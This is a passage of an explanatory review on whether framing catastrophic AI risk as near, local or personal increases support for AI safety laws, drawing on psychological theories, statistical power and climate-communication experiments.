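# Does making catastrophic AI risk feel near change public and policymaker support?

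## What it means for a danger to feel near, and why that might matter

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass harm, escapes human control or brings about human extinction. Governments can respond with precautionary policy, limiting or delaying AI development before harm occurs, for example through mandatory safety standards or a pause. How far they go depends partly on what voters and officials will support. Many campaigners and researchers believe that people would support strict rules more readily if the danger felt nearer. The same idea has shaped advice on climate communication since the 2000s.

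Suppose a pollster describes the same danger to two groups in different words, then asks both whether they support a law requiring companies to pass outside safety tests before releasing a powerful AI model. One group reads that advanced AI could some day escape human control and disable essential services around the world. The other reads that within two years an AI system could escape human control and cut the power to the hospital their own family uses. Which group is more likely to support the law?

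Psychologists who study distance do not agree that the hospital wording should be more persuasive than the global one, though intuitively it seems so. The two wordings also differ in date, place, victims and amount of detail, so even if the hospital wording were clearly more persuasive, we would not know which difference was responsible.

### Four distances, and one thing that is not a distance

*Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines psychological distance as how far something feels from oneself, here and now. An event can feel distant because it is far away in time or space, because it happens to strangers or people unlike oneself, or because it may never happen. Psychological closeness is the opposite.

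Campaigns often run several different words together. An imminent danger is close in time, a local one is close in space, and a personal one is close in social terms. Concreteness is another matter, because it concerns how much detail a description holds. A novel can describe the collapse of a foreign city in 2090 down to the smell of the stairwells, and a headline can announce with no detail at all that AI threatens your future this year. The pollster's global warning can change on one count while everything else stays put:

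| Aim | What changes | The warning with only that change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imminent | Time | AI could disable essential services around the world within two years |
| Local | Space | AI could some day disable essential services in your region |
| Personal | Social connection | AI could some day disable essential services for people like you and your family |
| Probable | Likelihood | AI will probably, some day, disable essential services around the world |
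| Concrete | Detail | AI could some day seize the software that runs the world's power grids, and water pumps and dialysis machines would stop |

The hospital wording makes four of these five changes at once. Published experiments have also changed several things at once. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) describes an earlier poster study in which the distant version was about rising seas, while the near version was about forest fires, beetle infestation or rising seas, depending on where the reader lived. Readers of the two posters were often responding to different harms as well as different distances.

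AI catastrophe fits these scales poorly. Human extinction can't be local, so a writer who wants a local story has to describe something smaller, such as a hospital without power. Readers then respond to a danger that is nearer but also milder. Changing the date or the probability avoids this problem, but experts disagree about both, so a campaigner who changes them is making a factual claim that may be wrong.

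Researchers usually measure closeness by asking people about it. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019), in *Climate Change From a Distance*, asked Australians how much they agreed that climate change would not affect their own or their family's lives for the time being. They also used sliders, including one that ran from "right now" to "in the very distant future". Both methods rely on people's reports of a feeling, and someone can know that a danger is forecast to be ten years away and still feel that it is unreal.

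### What the theories lead one to expect

Researchers use "proximising" to mean presenting a danger so that it feels closer. Those who recommend it seldom explain how it is supposed to work, so Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) reconstructed the reasoning in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*. The reasoning is that a near danger is easier to picture and seems more relevant to oneself, which makes people feel more worried and vulnerable, and worry leads them to act. People also tend to value an outcome less the later it comes, which economists call temporal discounting, so an earlier date should give the harm more weight.

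Every step is plausible. The best-known theory of psychological distance, however, does not lead to the same conclusion.

Construal level theory concerns how people mentally represent things. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman argued that people usually know little about distant events and so picture them through a few abstract features that convey the gist. As the event approaches, people add concrete and incidental details. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and a couple's love, but by the day before is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

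Whether nearness makes an option more appealing then depends on whether its concrete details are more attractive than the general idea. Trope and Liberman give the example of helping another person, which sounds good in the abstract but less good in concrete form, where it might mean giving a dollar to a homeless person in the New York subway late at night. People like the idea better when the act is planned for next year, because they think of it more abstractly. When the details are more pleasant than the general idea, nearness makes the option more attractive.

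An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to the safety law. Suppose a voter values the law's purpose (keeping people in charge of AI) at +2 and its details (delayed products, higher costs, inspectors) at −1, and judges the law by a weighted average of the two. With 80% of the weight on the purpose, the verdict is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. If everything feels closer and the purpose gets only half the weight, the verdict drops to 0.5, even though the voter's values haven't changed.

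In construal level theory, distance changes which considerations count, so the theory gives no reason to think that nearness alone makes people more willing to act, as long as the distant event will eventually matter to them. Brügger and colleagues even expect that making climate change feel near will reduce climate action among people with strong altruistic or environmental values, because it shifts their attention from those values to cost and inconvenience. With AI, a warning can make the catastrophe feel near while the law meant to address it still feels remote and abstract, and it isn't obvious which would then determine a voter's judgement.

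In the 2016 article, Brügger and colleagues tested directly for the shift in considerations. Some participants read a climate text about the UK, and others read the same text about the whole planet. When judging risks and possible responses, readers of the UK version relied more on their fear, while readers of the global version relied more on their general scepticism about climate change. The pattern appeared when the researchers measured fear but not when they manipulated it, so it may reflect traits of people who frighten easily. If the pattern held for AI, a near warning would make opinion on a safety law depend more on fear of AI and less on broad beliefs about whether catastrophe is realistic.

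The theory's central claim has since done poorly in a very large test. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments, one per dimension, in 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants. In the experiment on time, participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year and chose a concrete or an abstract description of each. For example, growing a garden could be described concretely as "planting seeds" or abstractly as "getting fresh vegetables". Distance in time made the answers more abstract by 0.08 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.92 SD in the original experiment. The SD is a unit for comparing effects across scales, and researchers conventionally count 0.2 SD as small and 0.5 SD as medium.

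Spatial distance and likelihood made even less difference, at 0.04 and 0.03 SD. Social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, contrary to the theory, but the effect vanished once the researchers allowed for the abstract descriptions sounding nicer. The same manipulations changed how far away things felt by 0.98 to 1.98 SD, so felt distance can evidently change a great deal while the way people think barely changes. Calderon and colleagues used only one measure of abstraction, though it is the most common one in the field, and Wang and colleagues likewise found no link between distance and abstraction in three climate studies. Construal level theory still shows that nearness need not raise support, but it is a poor basis for predicting that nearness will lower it.

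The availability heuristic offers more support for proximising. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in the early 1970s. People judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, so air crashes seem more common after a crash has filled the news. On this view, a vivid warning makes a catastrophe seem more likely by making it easier to imagine. The effect would come mostly from concrete detail, and the setting could be far away. Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so people's images of one have to come from films, smaller incidents or the message itself, and a detailed scenario might have more effect than an early date. Any effect should also shrink as the image fades.

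Fear is separate from distance, although nearness can produce it. In *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes two appraisals. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial, they stop there and the message has no effect. Witte uses this to explain why Americans were indifferent to a 1988 warning that some 80 million households should test for radon, a cause of lung cancer.

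If the threat seems serious, people judge whether the remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy). While their confidence in the remedy outweighs the threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes or behaviour. When the threat outweighs their confidence, they try to control their fear instead by refusing to think about the subject, denying the risk or resenting the message as manipulation. For someone with moderate confidence, a growing threat therefore increases acceptance of the message up to a critical point and reduces it beyond that.

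An AI catastrophe that feels nearer is a greater perceived threat, so under Witte's model people's response depends on whether they believe in the remedy. Witte classed nuclear reactor accidents and DNA technology as hazards with high perceived threat and low perceived efficacy, and AI catastrophe, which is both dreaded and unfamiliar, seems to belong with them. For a safety law, response efficacy means believing that the tests would prevent the disaster, which is hard for anyone who expects developers abroad to carry on regardless. Self-efficacy hardly matters to a respondent who only has to tick "support", but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to ring a legislator. The model also fits politics imperfectly, because Witte counts angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as fear control, a failure of communication, whereas a campaigner for stricter reactor rules would count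 them as a success.

Pooled evidence supports part of the model. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people and found that frightening messages had more effect on intentions and behaviour when they included evidence that the remedy works. Telling people they could carry it out made no difference. Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the model's prediction that, beyond a critical point, added threat turns people away. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people, and its co-author Dolores Albarracín said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were no identifiable circumstances in which fear messages backfire. Much of this research, though, concerns things a person can do alone, such as getting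 vaccinated or wearing sunscreen, unlike adopting an AI safety standard.

Terror management theory is the least encouraging theory for anyone who writes about extinction. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the idea that awareness of death is a constant source of anxiety. According to the theory, while a reminder of death is on people's minds, they push it away or tell themselves that they are not at risk. Once it has slipped from attention, they hold more tightly to the world view that gives their life meaning, which can include their politics. A warning that makes extinction feel near would then lead some readers to skip the message and others to hold their existing opinions more strongly. Supporters of regulation would want more of it and believers in unhindered technical progress would want less, so average support might not change.

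Brügger and colleagues cite climate research that fits parts of this theory. In that research, people avoid threatening information, doubt it, or pass responsibility to governments and companies, and they defend the existing social order more strongly when threatened. But evidence for the theory itself has weakened. Many Labs 4, a replication project across many laboratories, failed to reproduce one of its standard findings, that people who have just thought about their own death defend their world view more.

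### From message to closeness to support

These theories concern different outcomes, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. Closeness is how near the danger feels. Policy support is stated approval of a measure. Salience is how important people think the issue is compared with other problems, and action is what they do about it, such as voting, donating or writing to a representative. Someone can feel that an AI catastrophe is near and still oppose a safety law because they think it is useless, or approve of the law in polls without ever letting it affect their vote.

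Surveys and trials support the idea that concern about a danger doesn't always lead to action. In a British survey described by Brügger and colleagues, people worried more about climate change when they expected it soon, thought it certain, and saw it affecting their own area and people like themselves. But people who saw it as a distant threat were more willing to act. According to Wang and colleagues, the willing respondents were those who thought developing countries would suffer, so concern for strangers may have moved them more than fear for themselves. Frightening messages can also change opinions more than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. The only study that recorded actual vaccinations found that a frightening flipchart led to no more tetanus vaccinations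 than a plain one.

A simple equation keeps the steps from message to support apart:

total effect = a × b + c

Here *a* is the message's effect on how close the danger feels, in standard deviations (SDs), and *b* is the number of SDs by which support rises for each SD of closeness. The term *c* covers the message's other effects on support. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.3, the message raises support by 0.12 SD through closeness. Because *b* is usually well below 1, a message can make a danger feel noticeably nearer and still change support very little.

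The other effects in c can be positive or negative. A good argument for the law raises c whether or not the danger feels any closer. Distrust of whoever sent the message, resentment at being frightened, and a new awareness of what the law would cost all lower it. If c were −0.12, the message in the example would have no total effect, even though making the danger feel closer had raised support as the campaigner hoped.

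A survey experiment randomly assigns each respondent a message, so the groups are alike at the start and any later difference in closeness or support can be attributed to the message. That makes a (the message's effect on closeness) and the total effect trustworthy. But how close each person feels the danger is isn't randomly assigned, so b (the link between closeness and support) is usually only a correlation. An anxious temperament may make someone both feel that AI is near and want it regulated. Support may also affect closeness, as when a person who already favours strict rules reports that the danger is close because it justifies them. People also tend to give consistent answers to two similar questions asked a minute apart.

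The error can be large. Suppose surveys put b at 0.5, but only 0.2 of that is causal. For a message with an a of 0.4, a campaigner would expect a gain of 0.20 SD through closeness and get 0.08 SD. The measured total would still be right, but splitting it with the inflated b would credit too much to closeness and make c too low by the same amount. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with climate change: people who felt closer to it reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, but an experiment that manipulated distance did not increase that behaviour.

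Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *The As-If Machine*, in which participants wrote stories with an AI system about a policy risk disrupting their own lives. The researchers did not randomise closeness, so their estimates cannot establish that it caused the change in policy attitudes. They also calculated how strong a hidden influence would have to be to explain the link away. In their first experiment, it would have had to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and support that their model left unexplained. That is a high threshold, but a hidden influence could perhaps reach it when the same person answers both sets of questions in one sitting.

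An experiment can't change closeness alone, because every message also brings its own c. The nearest substitute is to test many messages that have little in common and raise closeness by different amounts, then see whether support rises more where closeness does. Ashkinaze and colleagues studied two topics and found that closeness rose by nearly the same amount for both but the change in support differed, which is evidence against a single b that holds for every risk.

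### When a study finds no effect

Many experiments on proximising report no significant difference in support. How much that means depends on how many people took part. Two groups of n people differ a little by chance even if the message does nothing, and in SD units the typical size of that chance difference, its standard error, is √(2/n). By convention, researchers call a result significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and they want a study to reach that mark four times in five if the effect is real. That takes a further 0.84 standard errors. The two numbers add up to 2.8, which gives a rule of thumb:

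smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n) SD

The table below applies it. The last column converts the result into percentage points, roughly as a poll would report it, using the fact that one SD is 50 points for a yes-or-no question on which people split evenly.

| People per group | Smallest reliably detectable difference | Equivalent in a poll split 50–50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.63 SD | about 31 points |
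| 100 | 0.40 SD | about 20 points |
| 300 | 0.23 SD | about 11 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 SD | about 6 points |
| 2,500 | 0.08 SD | about 4 points |

The first study in the 2016 article by Brügger and colleagues had 80 students, or about 40 per group, so it could have missed a shift large enough to change the result of a referendum. Small samples are common throughout the literature on distance. Calderon and colleagues calculated that the median earlier experiment on distance and abstraction could reliably detect only effects of 0.68 SD or more, and that detecting the 0.08 SD effect they found for time would take 4,927 people in two groups. If journals prefer significant results, small samples also lead to overestimates, because the small studies that get published will be those in which chance exaggerated the effect.

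A confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more informative than the word "significant". In their experiment on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues had about 340 people per group. Support was 0.10 SD higher among people who had written about losing timely medical care than among those who had written about something unrelated, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.24 SD. The result was not significant, but it is compatible with both no effect and a gain of around 12 points on an evenly split question, which would be valuable to any campaign. To conclude that a message does nothing useful, a researcher needs an interval that excludes every effect large enough to matter. If a 5-point gain matters, the study must be able to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, which takes roughly 1,570 people per group.

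Testing whether a message moves different people in opposite directions takes even more participants. When a study splits its sample into two equal camps and compares the message's effect between them, the standard error is twice that of the overall effect, so a study with 300 people per group can reliably detect only a gap of at least about 0.46 SD between the camps. A study of ordinary size could easily miss the polarising reaction that terror management theory predicts.

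Sample size is only one possible explanation for a null result. Another is that the message never changed closeness, so that a in the equation was near zero. The two climate texts that Brügger and colleagues gave their students differed in just three places, where one said "UK" and the other referred to the world. When the researchers checked whether the near text produced more concrete thinking, they found no significant difference. Researchers who want to know whether closeness matters should therefore measure it directly and report it beside support. The comparison group matters too, because a near message that works better than no message may do no better than a distant message on the same subject. In that case, the information helped and the nearness added nothing. There can also be a ceiling effect: if four people in five already favour a law, no message can add more than 20 points.

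## Climate experiments that made the effects local, immediate or personal

Much advice on climate communication is based on the belief that people do little about climate change because it seems remote. FDSD's *Managing the Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (2016), a typical example, argues that the danger feels "not here" and "not now", so it rarely seems relevant to everyday life. The usual remedy is to replace distant images, such as polar bears, with examples from the audience's own town. The Australian Psychological Society, for example, recommends drawing attention to the growing number of very hot days in people's own region.

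In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls, studies that correlate felt distance with action, and 30 experiments that tried to make climate change feel closer. They concluded that most people already see climate change as close, that people who see it as distant don't necessarily do less about it, and that making it feel closer does not reliably increase climate action. They counted support for environmental policies as action, along with donations and habits such as driving less. The environmental news outlet Grist reported that only 6% of the guides that recommended talking about local impacts mentioned how weak the evidence for doing so was.

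### Most people already see climate change as close

In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70% said that climate change threatened their own country within the next 20 years, and 41% called the threat very serious. As early as 1997, 48% of Americans in a Gallup poll thought that climate change was already happening.

The belief that most people see climate change as distant may come partly from a misread survey. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, a 2011 British study cited more than 1,300 times, found that over half of respondents expected to see the effects where they lived. Van Valkengoed told Grist that people often cite it as if it had found the opposite. She also worries that the myth does harm, since people who think nobody else is concerned may do less themselves. Ben Newell, a psychologist, raises the same possibility in UNSW's *Most people already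 think climate change is 'here and now'*.

Polls don't fully show how near climate change feels, however. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) also covered studies in which people spoke or wrote freely, and distance came up often in these studies. When researchers asked people to write ten statements about climate change, many described it as far away. In group discussions of a set of pictures, participants linked climate change most strongly with distant, abstract images, although pictures of local events stirred stronger feelings. Someone can tell a pollster that climate change will harm their country within 20 years and still think first of a melting ice shelf. There may therefore be some distance for proximising to reduce, though less than campaigners supposed.

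### People who feel closer do not always support more

Many of the correlational studies in the 2022 review link feeling closer to climate change with greater willingness to cut emissions. The link with policy support is shakier, and two Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues illustrate why. Respondents chose among five options in an imaginary referendum, from no emissions cut at no cost to a 25% cut costing $1,200 a year per person. The further away climate change felt, the smaller the cut people tended to choose, with a correlation of −0.53 among 217 people in 2014 and −0.41 among 216 people in 2016.

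After the researchers controlled for scepticism about climate change and other traits, distance barely predicted the vote in either survey. Distance and scepticism had a correlation of 0.79 in the first survey and 0.74 in the second, so the two questionnaires were measuring much the same thing. Someone who thinks climate change is a hoax will also say that it won't affect their family. But if feeling close to climate change makes people less sceptical, the adjustment removes a real effect along with the spurious one. Surveys that link feeling close to an AI catastrophe with support for AI regulation will have the same problem, because some of that closeness will just be the belief that the danger is real.

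Keller and colleagues describe a survey by Fesenfeld and Rinscheid in which people who saw climate change as close in time were more supportive of climate policy in general, but no more supportive of measures that would require personal sacrifice, such as restrictions on meat or fossil-fuel cars.

### Experiments that changed the distance

Experiments that randomly assign people to see climate change as near or distant are a better test. Keller and colleagues reviewed 51 of them, 45 with Western participants. In the most common design, some people read about or watch climate impacts close to home, and others see impacts far away or far in the future. The results are inconsistent. The review cites two experiments in which the near version produced more policy support, two in which the distant version did, and a larger number in which distance made no difference. Of the 30 experiments van Valkengoed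 and colleagues examined, more than 80% produced no evidence that the strategy of making climate change feel closer worked.

A count like that weights a study of 80 students the same as a study of thousands, so the individual experiments are more informative.

Brügger and colleagues ran two experiments in Britain. In the first, the small student study described earlier, support for climate policy averaged 3.58 out of 5 after the UK text and 3.54 after the global one. Because those texts hardly differed, the researchers made the contrast much stronger in the second experiment, where each text referred to either the UK or the world more than 20 times. The 330 participants also watched a three-minute video about climate change, in either a frightening version with dramatic music and cow carcasses or a calmer one.

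The UK text made local and personal harm seem more likely, by about 0.25 SD, but policy support was almost the same after the UK text (3.37) as after the global one (3.36). The frightening video raised fear by about 0.6 SD, but policy support was only slightly higher than after the calm version (3.39 against 3.34). Participants who reported more fear did support climate policy more, so a survey alone would have suggested that frightening people increases support.

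Even 20 references to the UK barely changed how near climate change felt. The shift (*a* in the previous section's equation) was about 0.2 SD, small enough that chance could explain it. If *b* were 0.3, closeness would have raised support by 0.06 SD, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 4,400 people per group. The experiment had about 165 per group, so it is good evidence that this text was not a powerful message but weak evidence about whether closeness matters. In a separate analysis of the same data, Brügger found that readers of the near text saw more risk and were more willing to act, but that some disliked the text, which brought both back down (the *c* in the equation).

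Wang and colleagues showed students in Perth an animated map of rainfall declining across Western Australia. They changed only the years on the map, so that the drought arrived by 2014 (the year before the experiment), 2050 or 2085. Each student had ten $1 coins and could put any number in a box for a charity that restores the region's natural landscape. The 319 students gave about $6 on average. The date made no significant difference to donations, willingness to make sacrifices for the environment, or even how distant climate change felt.

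The students who saw the drought as already here tended, if anything, to give less. The researchers suggest that these students took the current rainfall as normal because they were living with it and it didn't look like a disaster. With around 90 students per date, the trend could easily be due to chance, but telling people that a catastrophe has already begun could plausibly backfire in this way.

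The most careful of these experiments is a registered report, a format in which a journal accepts the study plan before anyone collects data. In *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather*, Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2025) asked 102 UK residents to rate 17 countries on familiarity, similarity and other measures of connection. They then wrote a flood story modelled on BBC reports and set it in either Germany, which the raters felt fairly close to, or Madagascar, which they didn't. A third group read a general article on climate change and flooding that mentioned no places or people. In all, 972 UK residents took part.

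The Germany story drew more emotional language when readers summarised it for a friend. On the researchers' questionnaire, though, the two flood stories produced almost identical levels of sadness and worry, both about a quarter of an SD above the general article. Shame and embarrassment were lowest after the Germany story and highest after the general article, whose readers also felt more hopeful than the Germany group. Perceived risk, policy support and donations hardly differed:

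| Average response | Germany | Madagascar | General article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal risk (out of 5) | 3.36 | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| Policy support (out of 5) | 4.01 | 4.05 | 4.03 |
| Donation from a possible £50 prize | £17.30 | £17.50 | £17.50 |

This null result is stronger evidence than the earlier ones because the researchers ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size, and ruled out differences of the size conventionally called small. Calculated from their averages, the 95% confidence interval for the German story's advantage in policy support has an upper limit of about 0.1 SD, or five points in an evenly split poll. Support was already high, which may have left little room for an increase, but the result stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for this ceiling effect. The experiment didn't test how people would react to a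 flood in their own county. The researchers deliberately left out the UK because participants' own experiences of flooding would have confounded the comparison.

*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) reports two experiments that used local disasters, both in Texas. In the first, 472 Texans read about extreme weather. The text used Hurricane Imelda, which hit Texas in 2019, as its example, or Cyclone Idai, which hit Africa the same year, or gave no example. Imelda did not make climate change feel closer, and risk perception, policy support and intentions did not differ significantly between the groups. One possible reason is a floor effect, meaning that climate change already felt too close for the example to bring it much closer. Nearly half of the participants had lived through a hurricane, and about three-quarters of the sample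 placed themselves at the midpoint of the distance scale or closer. However, the researchers measured distance only after the reading, so even the text without an example may have made climate change feel closer.

In the second experiment, which had 414 participants, the researchers tried to evoke anxiety directly. Some participants wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious. Others read and summarised a short text about the Smokehouse Creek fire, which had burned in Texas two months earlier, and a control group described their evening routine. The personal writing task produced the most anxiety, followed by the text about the local fire. More anxious participants saw greater risk, supported more climate policy and put more effort into a tedious number-checking task that earned small donations for an environmental group.

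The researchers conclude that evoking anxiety may be a better strategy than describing local impacts. Participants were randomly assigned their writing topics, so the evidence that the tasks affected anxiety is good. The link between anxiety and policy support is only a correlation, and people who are anxious about climate change tend to want action whether or not they have done a writing task. Neither task raised policy support except indirectly, in a statistical estimate of the effect through anxiety. Brügger and colleagues' experiment gives reason for caution about that estimate, because people with higher measured fear supported policy more, but the frightening video did not increase support. The local fire text also directly reduced people's willingness to share a post about cutting emissions through diet, which the researchers think may be because a huge fire makes personal effort look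 futile.

### Why the results differ

Many manipulations fail at the first step. Among the experiments that contrasted near with distant impacts, Keller and colleagues found 23 that checked whether the message had changed felt distance or abstract thinking. Thirteen succeeded on every dimension they aimed at and seven on some. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues likewise found that felt distance responded inconsistently when they changed who would suffer and when. Shifts also range from barely detectable to very large, as these examples from the 2022 review show (some converted to SDs from other measures):

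| What researchers varied | Participants | Shift in felt distance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text and pictures of near or far impacts | 152 UK residents | 0.90 SD | Stronger intentions to act |
| Text on near or far impacts | 508 UK residents | 0.87 SD for place, 0.47 SD for people | No significant direct difference in intentions |
| Videos of near or far impacts | 333 Australians | 0.3 to 0.5 SD, except for time | Stronger intentions to act |
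| A future year marked on a long or short timeline | 147 Canadian students | 0.36 SD | No significant difference in intentions |
| A zoomed-out or zoomed-in map, scrolled from home to the Maldives | 251 Americans | 0.33 SD | No significant difference in policy support |
| Text on near or far impacts and solutions | 1,282 Americans | About 0.1 SD for place and for people | No significant difference in policy support |

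Larger shifts in felt distance did not always come with better results. The text that produced the 0.87 SD shift had no significant direct effect on intentions, while videos that produced a smaller shift did. The positive results for policy support are also limited evidence that felt distance matters, because the two experiments that the review cites for them, one with 1,098 Americans and one with 198, did not directly check it. Something else in the near versions may have caused those results.

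The experiments also measured different outcomes. Some measured intentions and others donations or support for laws. Policies themselves can be near or far in place or time. Sparkman and colleagues showed 3,587 Japanese residents pairs of policies that varied in place, timing and other features, and asked which they preferred. Policies whose benefits were far away or far in the future got less support. In a smaller American study, people who felt distant from climate change supported policies that would start later but not ones that would start now, while people who felt close to it supported both. A campaigner can change the distance of the danger or of the law, but experiments on one provide little evidence about the other.

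Some people care more about distant victims than near ones. In the flood experiment, readers expressed slightly more care for Madagascar than for Germany and thought it much more vulnerable, by 0.94 SD. When Klinsky and colleagues asked people to divide climate funds among countries, some gave more to countries they identified with, while others gave most to the country furthest away, perhaps because it seemed most in need. If a story set nearby increases readers' sense of personal risk but reduces their sympathy for poor countries, average support can stay the same even though both feelings affect it.

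Different audiences might also respond differently, but the evidence for that is thin. In a study of 99 participants in three groups, Schoenefeld and McCauley reported that people who put a high value on their own success and power became less willing to act after reading about local climate impacts. The Texas researchers looked for the same reaction among 472 people and did not find it. In another experiment, American conservatives supported climate policy most when the impacts were nearby but far in the future, in New York in 2066. That study divided 193 American students among seven versions, with fewer than 30 per version, which is far too few to establish how conservatives respond.

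### The case for proximising

Defenders of proximising can reasonably argue that hardly any experiments have tested it properly. If a text replaces "the world" with "the UK" and readers feel no closer to climate change, the experiment has tested the wording but not whether feeling closer increases support. Floor effects add to the problem, because it is hard to make climate change feel closer to people it has already harmed, such as Texans whose homes it has damaged.

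The best evidence for making climate change feel near comes from Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *Going the distance*. They told 349 French students about either immediate or distant consequences of climate change, then asked some of them to relate those consequences to their own direct experience. Immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who had made this personal connection. The combination also increased perceived risk, emotion and engagement in cutting emissions, which the researchers attribute to the change in felt distance. The evidence for that explanation is partly correlational, and students in one country are a narrow sample. Still, the experiment suggests that many others failed because reading that a danger is near may do little until readers connect it to their own lives.

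Other active tasks also seem to work better than passive reading. In Shrum's study of 1,879 Americans, some wrote a letter to a future generation about climate change, while others wrote an essay about its impacts or about an unrelated topic. Writing the letter made 2050 feel closer than writing either essay did.

A manipulation that shifted closeness by 0.87 SD, as in the table, would raise support by 0.17 SD if *b* were 0.2. An experiment with 508 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 SD or more, so it could have missed a worthwhile gain. But that gain would require an unusually strong manipulation, and most campaigns achieve much less.

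Small samples can't explain every null result either. In an experiment by Fesenfeld and Rinscheid, 4,225 Germans and 4,877 Americans read about climate impacts that were either soon or far off. The two versions produced no difference in support for climate policy in general or for costly measures on meat and cars. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment could have detected an effect of about 0.1 SD in each country. It did not directly check whether the text made climate change feel closer, so the text may have failed to do that. But campaigners mostly have texts, posters and videos to work with, and asking each voter to write about their own life is much harder to do on a large scale. Later trials, including one in 63 countries, have compared many messages at once, so they can show whether making climate change feel closer works better than other messages.

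### What carries over to AI catastrophe

Climate researchers can draw on events that have already happened, such as Hurricane Imelda, the Smokehouse Creek fire and Perth's falling rainfall. The method that worked for Langlais and colleagues needs people who have experienced something relevant, and nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. A campaigner could ask people to start from something smaller, such as a phone scam with a cloned voice, but that might make fraud feel closer without doing the same for loss of control over AI.

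The alternative is to invent a local disaster, but readers can discount it as fiction. Participants in the flood experiment knew that the articles were fictional. When the researchers asked how they had dealt with distress, or how they would advise a distressed friend, some reminded themselves that the event wasn't real or was a long way off. Readers of an invented AI disaster could do the same, and could also tell themselves that nothing like it has ever happened.

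Tasks about the future don't need a past event, so they could be used for AI as well as climate. People could mark 2035 on a timeline that ends in either 2040 or 2100, or write to someone living in 2050. The timeline also changes how near a date feels without making any claim about when the catastrophe will happen. Evidence of its effect on behaviour is mixed: two small Canadian experiments linked it with more environmentally friendly intentions or behaviour, but the experiment in the table did not.

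Sympathy for distant victims may carry over less well to AI risk. Climate change moves people partly because it harms poor countries that did little to cause it, and they can feel that concern without feeling personally threatened. Human extinction would spare no one, so it has no obvious counterpart to a country like Madagascar. A campaigner could still point to people with no say over AI development, including future generations, but none of these experiments tested that appeal.

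The climate results may be too pessimistic about *a*, the effect of a message on how near the danger feels, when applied to AI. People have been hearing about climate change for decades and many have firm, partisan views on it, whereas opinions on AI catastrophe have had less time to harden. And if most people start out feeling further from AI catastrophe than Texans feel from hurricanes, a message has more room to bring it closer. Neither point is a reason to expect a larger *b*, the effect of that nearness on policy support. The climate evidence suggests that *b* is smaller when a policy asks people to give up more. Mandatory safety tests resemble climate policy in general, which people who felt close to the danger were more willing to support. A pause that took away tools people use every day might be more like a tax on meat.

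## Large climate trials that compared many messages at once

Most climate experiments compare two or three messages, and each experiment has its own participants and questions. Comparing results from two experiments can't show whether, say, a local flood story works better than a statement that scientists agree, because a different audience or an easier question could explain the gap. Since 2022, researchers have run much larger trials that test many messages in the same way, which lets them compare messages that make climate change feel closer with other kinds.

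### How a message tournament works

In an intervention tournament, or megastudy, researchers randomly assign each participant to one of many messages or to a single control group. Everyone then answers the same questions, so the researchers can rank the messages. Sharing a control group also reduces the number of participants needed. With 5,000 participants per group, testing 11 messages in separate experiments would require 110,000 people, while a tournament would require 60,000.

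Testing many messages in one trial also makes selective reporting harder, because the results for messages that failed appear with the results for those that worked. Researchers usually preregister these trials, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data.

The message that ranks first in these trials has probably benefited from luck as well as merit, so its measured effect tends to be too large. With enough comparisons, some useless messages will also appear to work. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, corrected for both problems. They made 68 comparisons, of which three or four would have looked significant by chance even if no message had any effect. These trials also usually test only one or two versions of each idea, so a badly written task about nearness could make nearness itself look useless.

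### The 63-country trial

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, invited behavioural scientists to propose short tasks and chose 11 of the 36 proposals. Their analysis covers 59,440 people in 63 countries who passed attention checks between July 2022 and July 2023. The control group read a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*. With about 5,000 people per group, the trial could reliably detect differences of around 0.06 SD, far smaller than most earlier experiments could detect.

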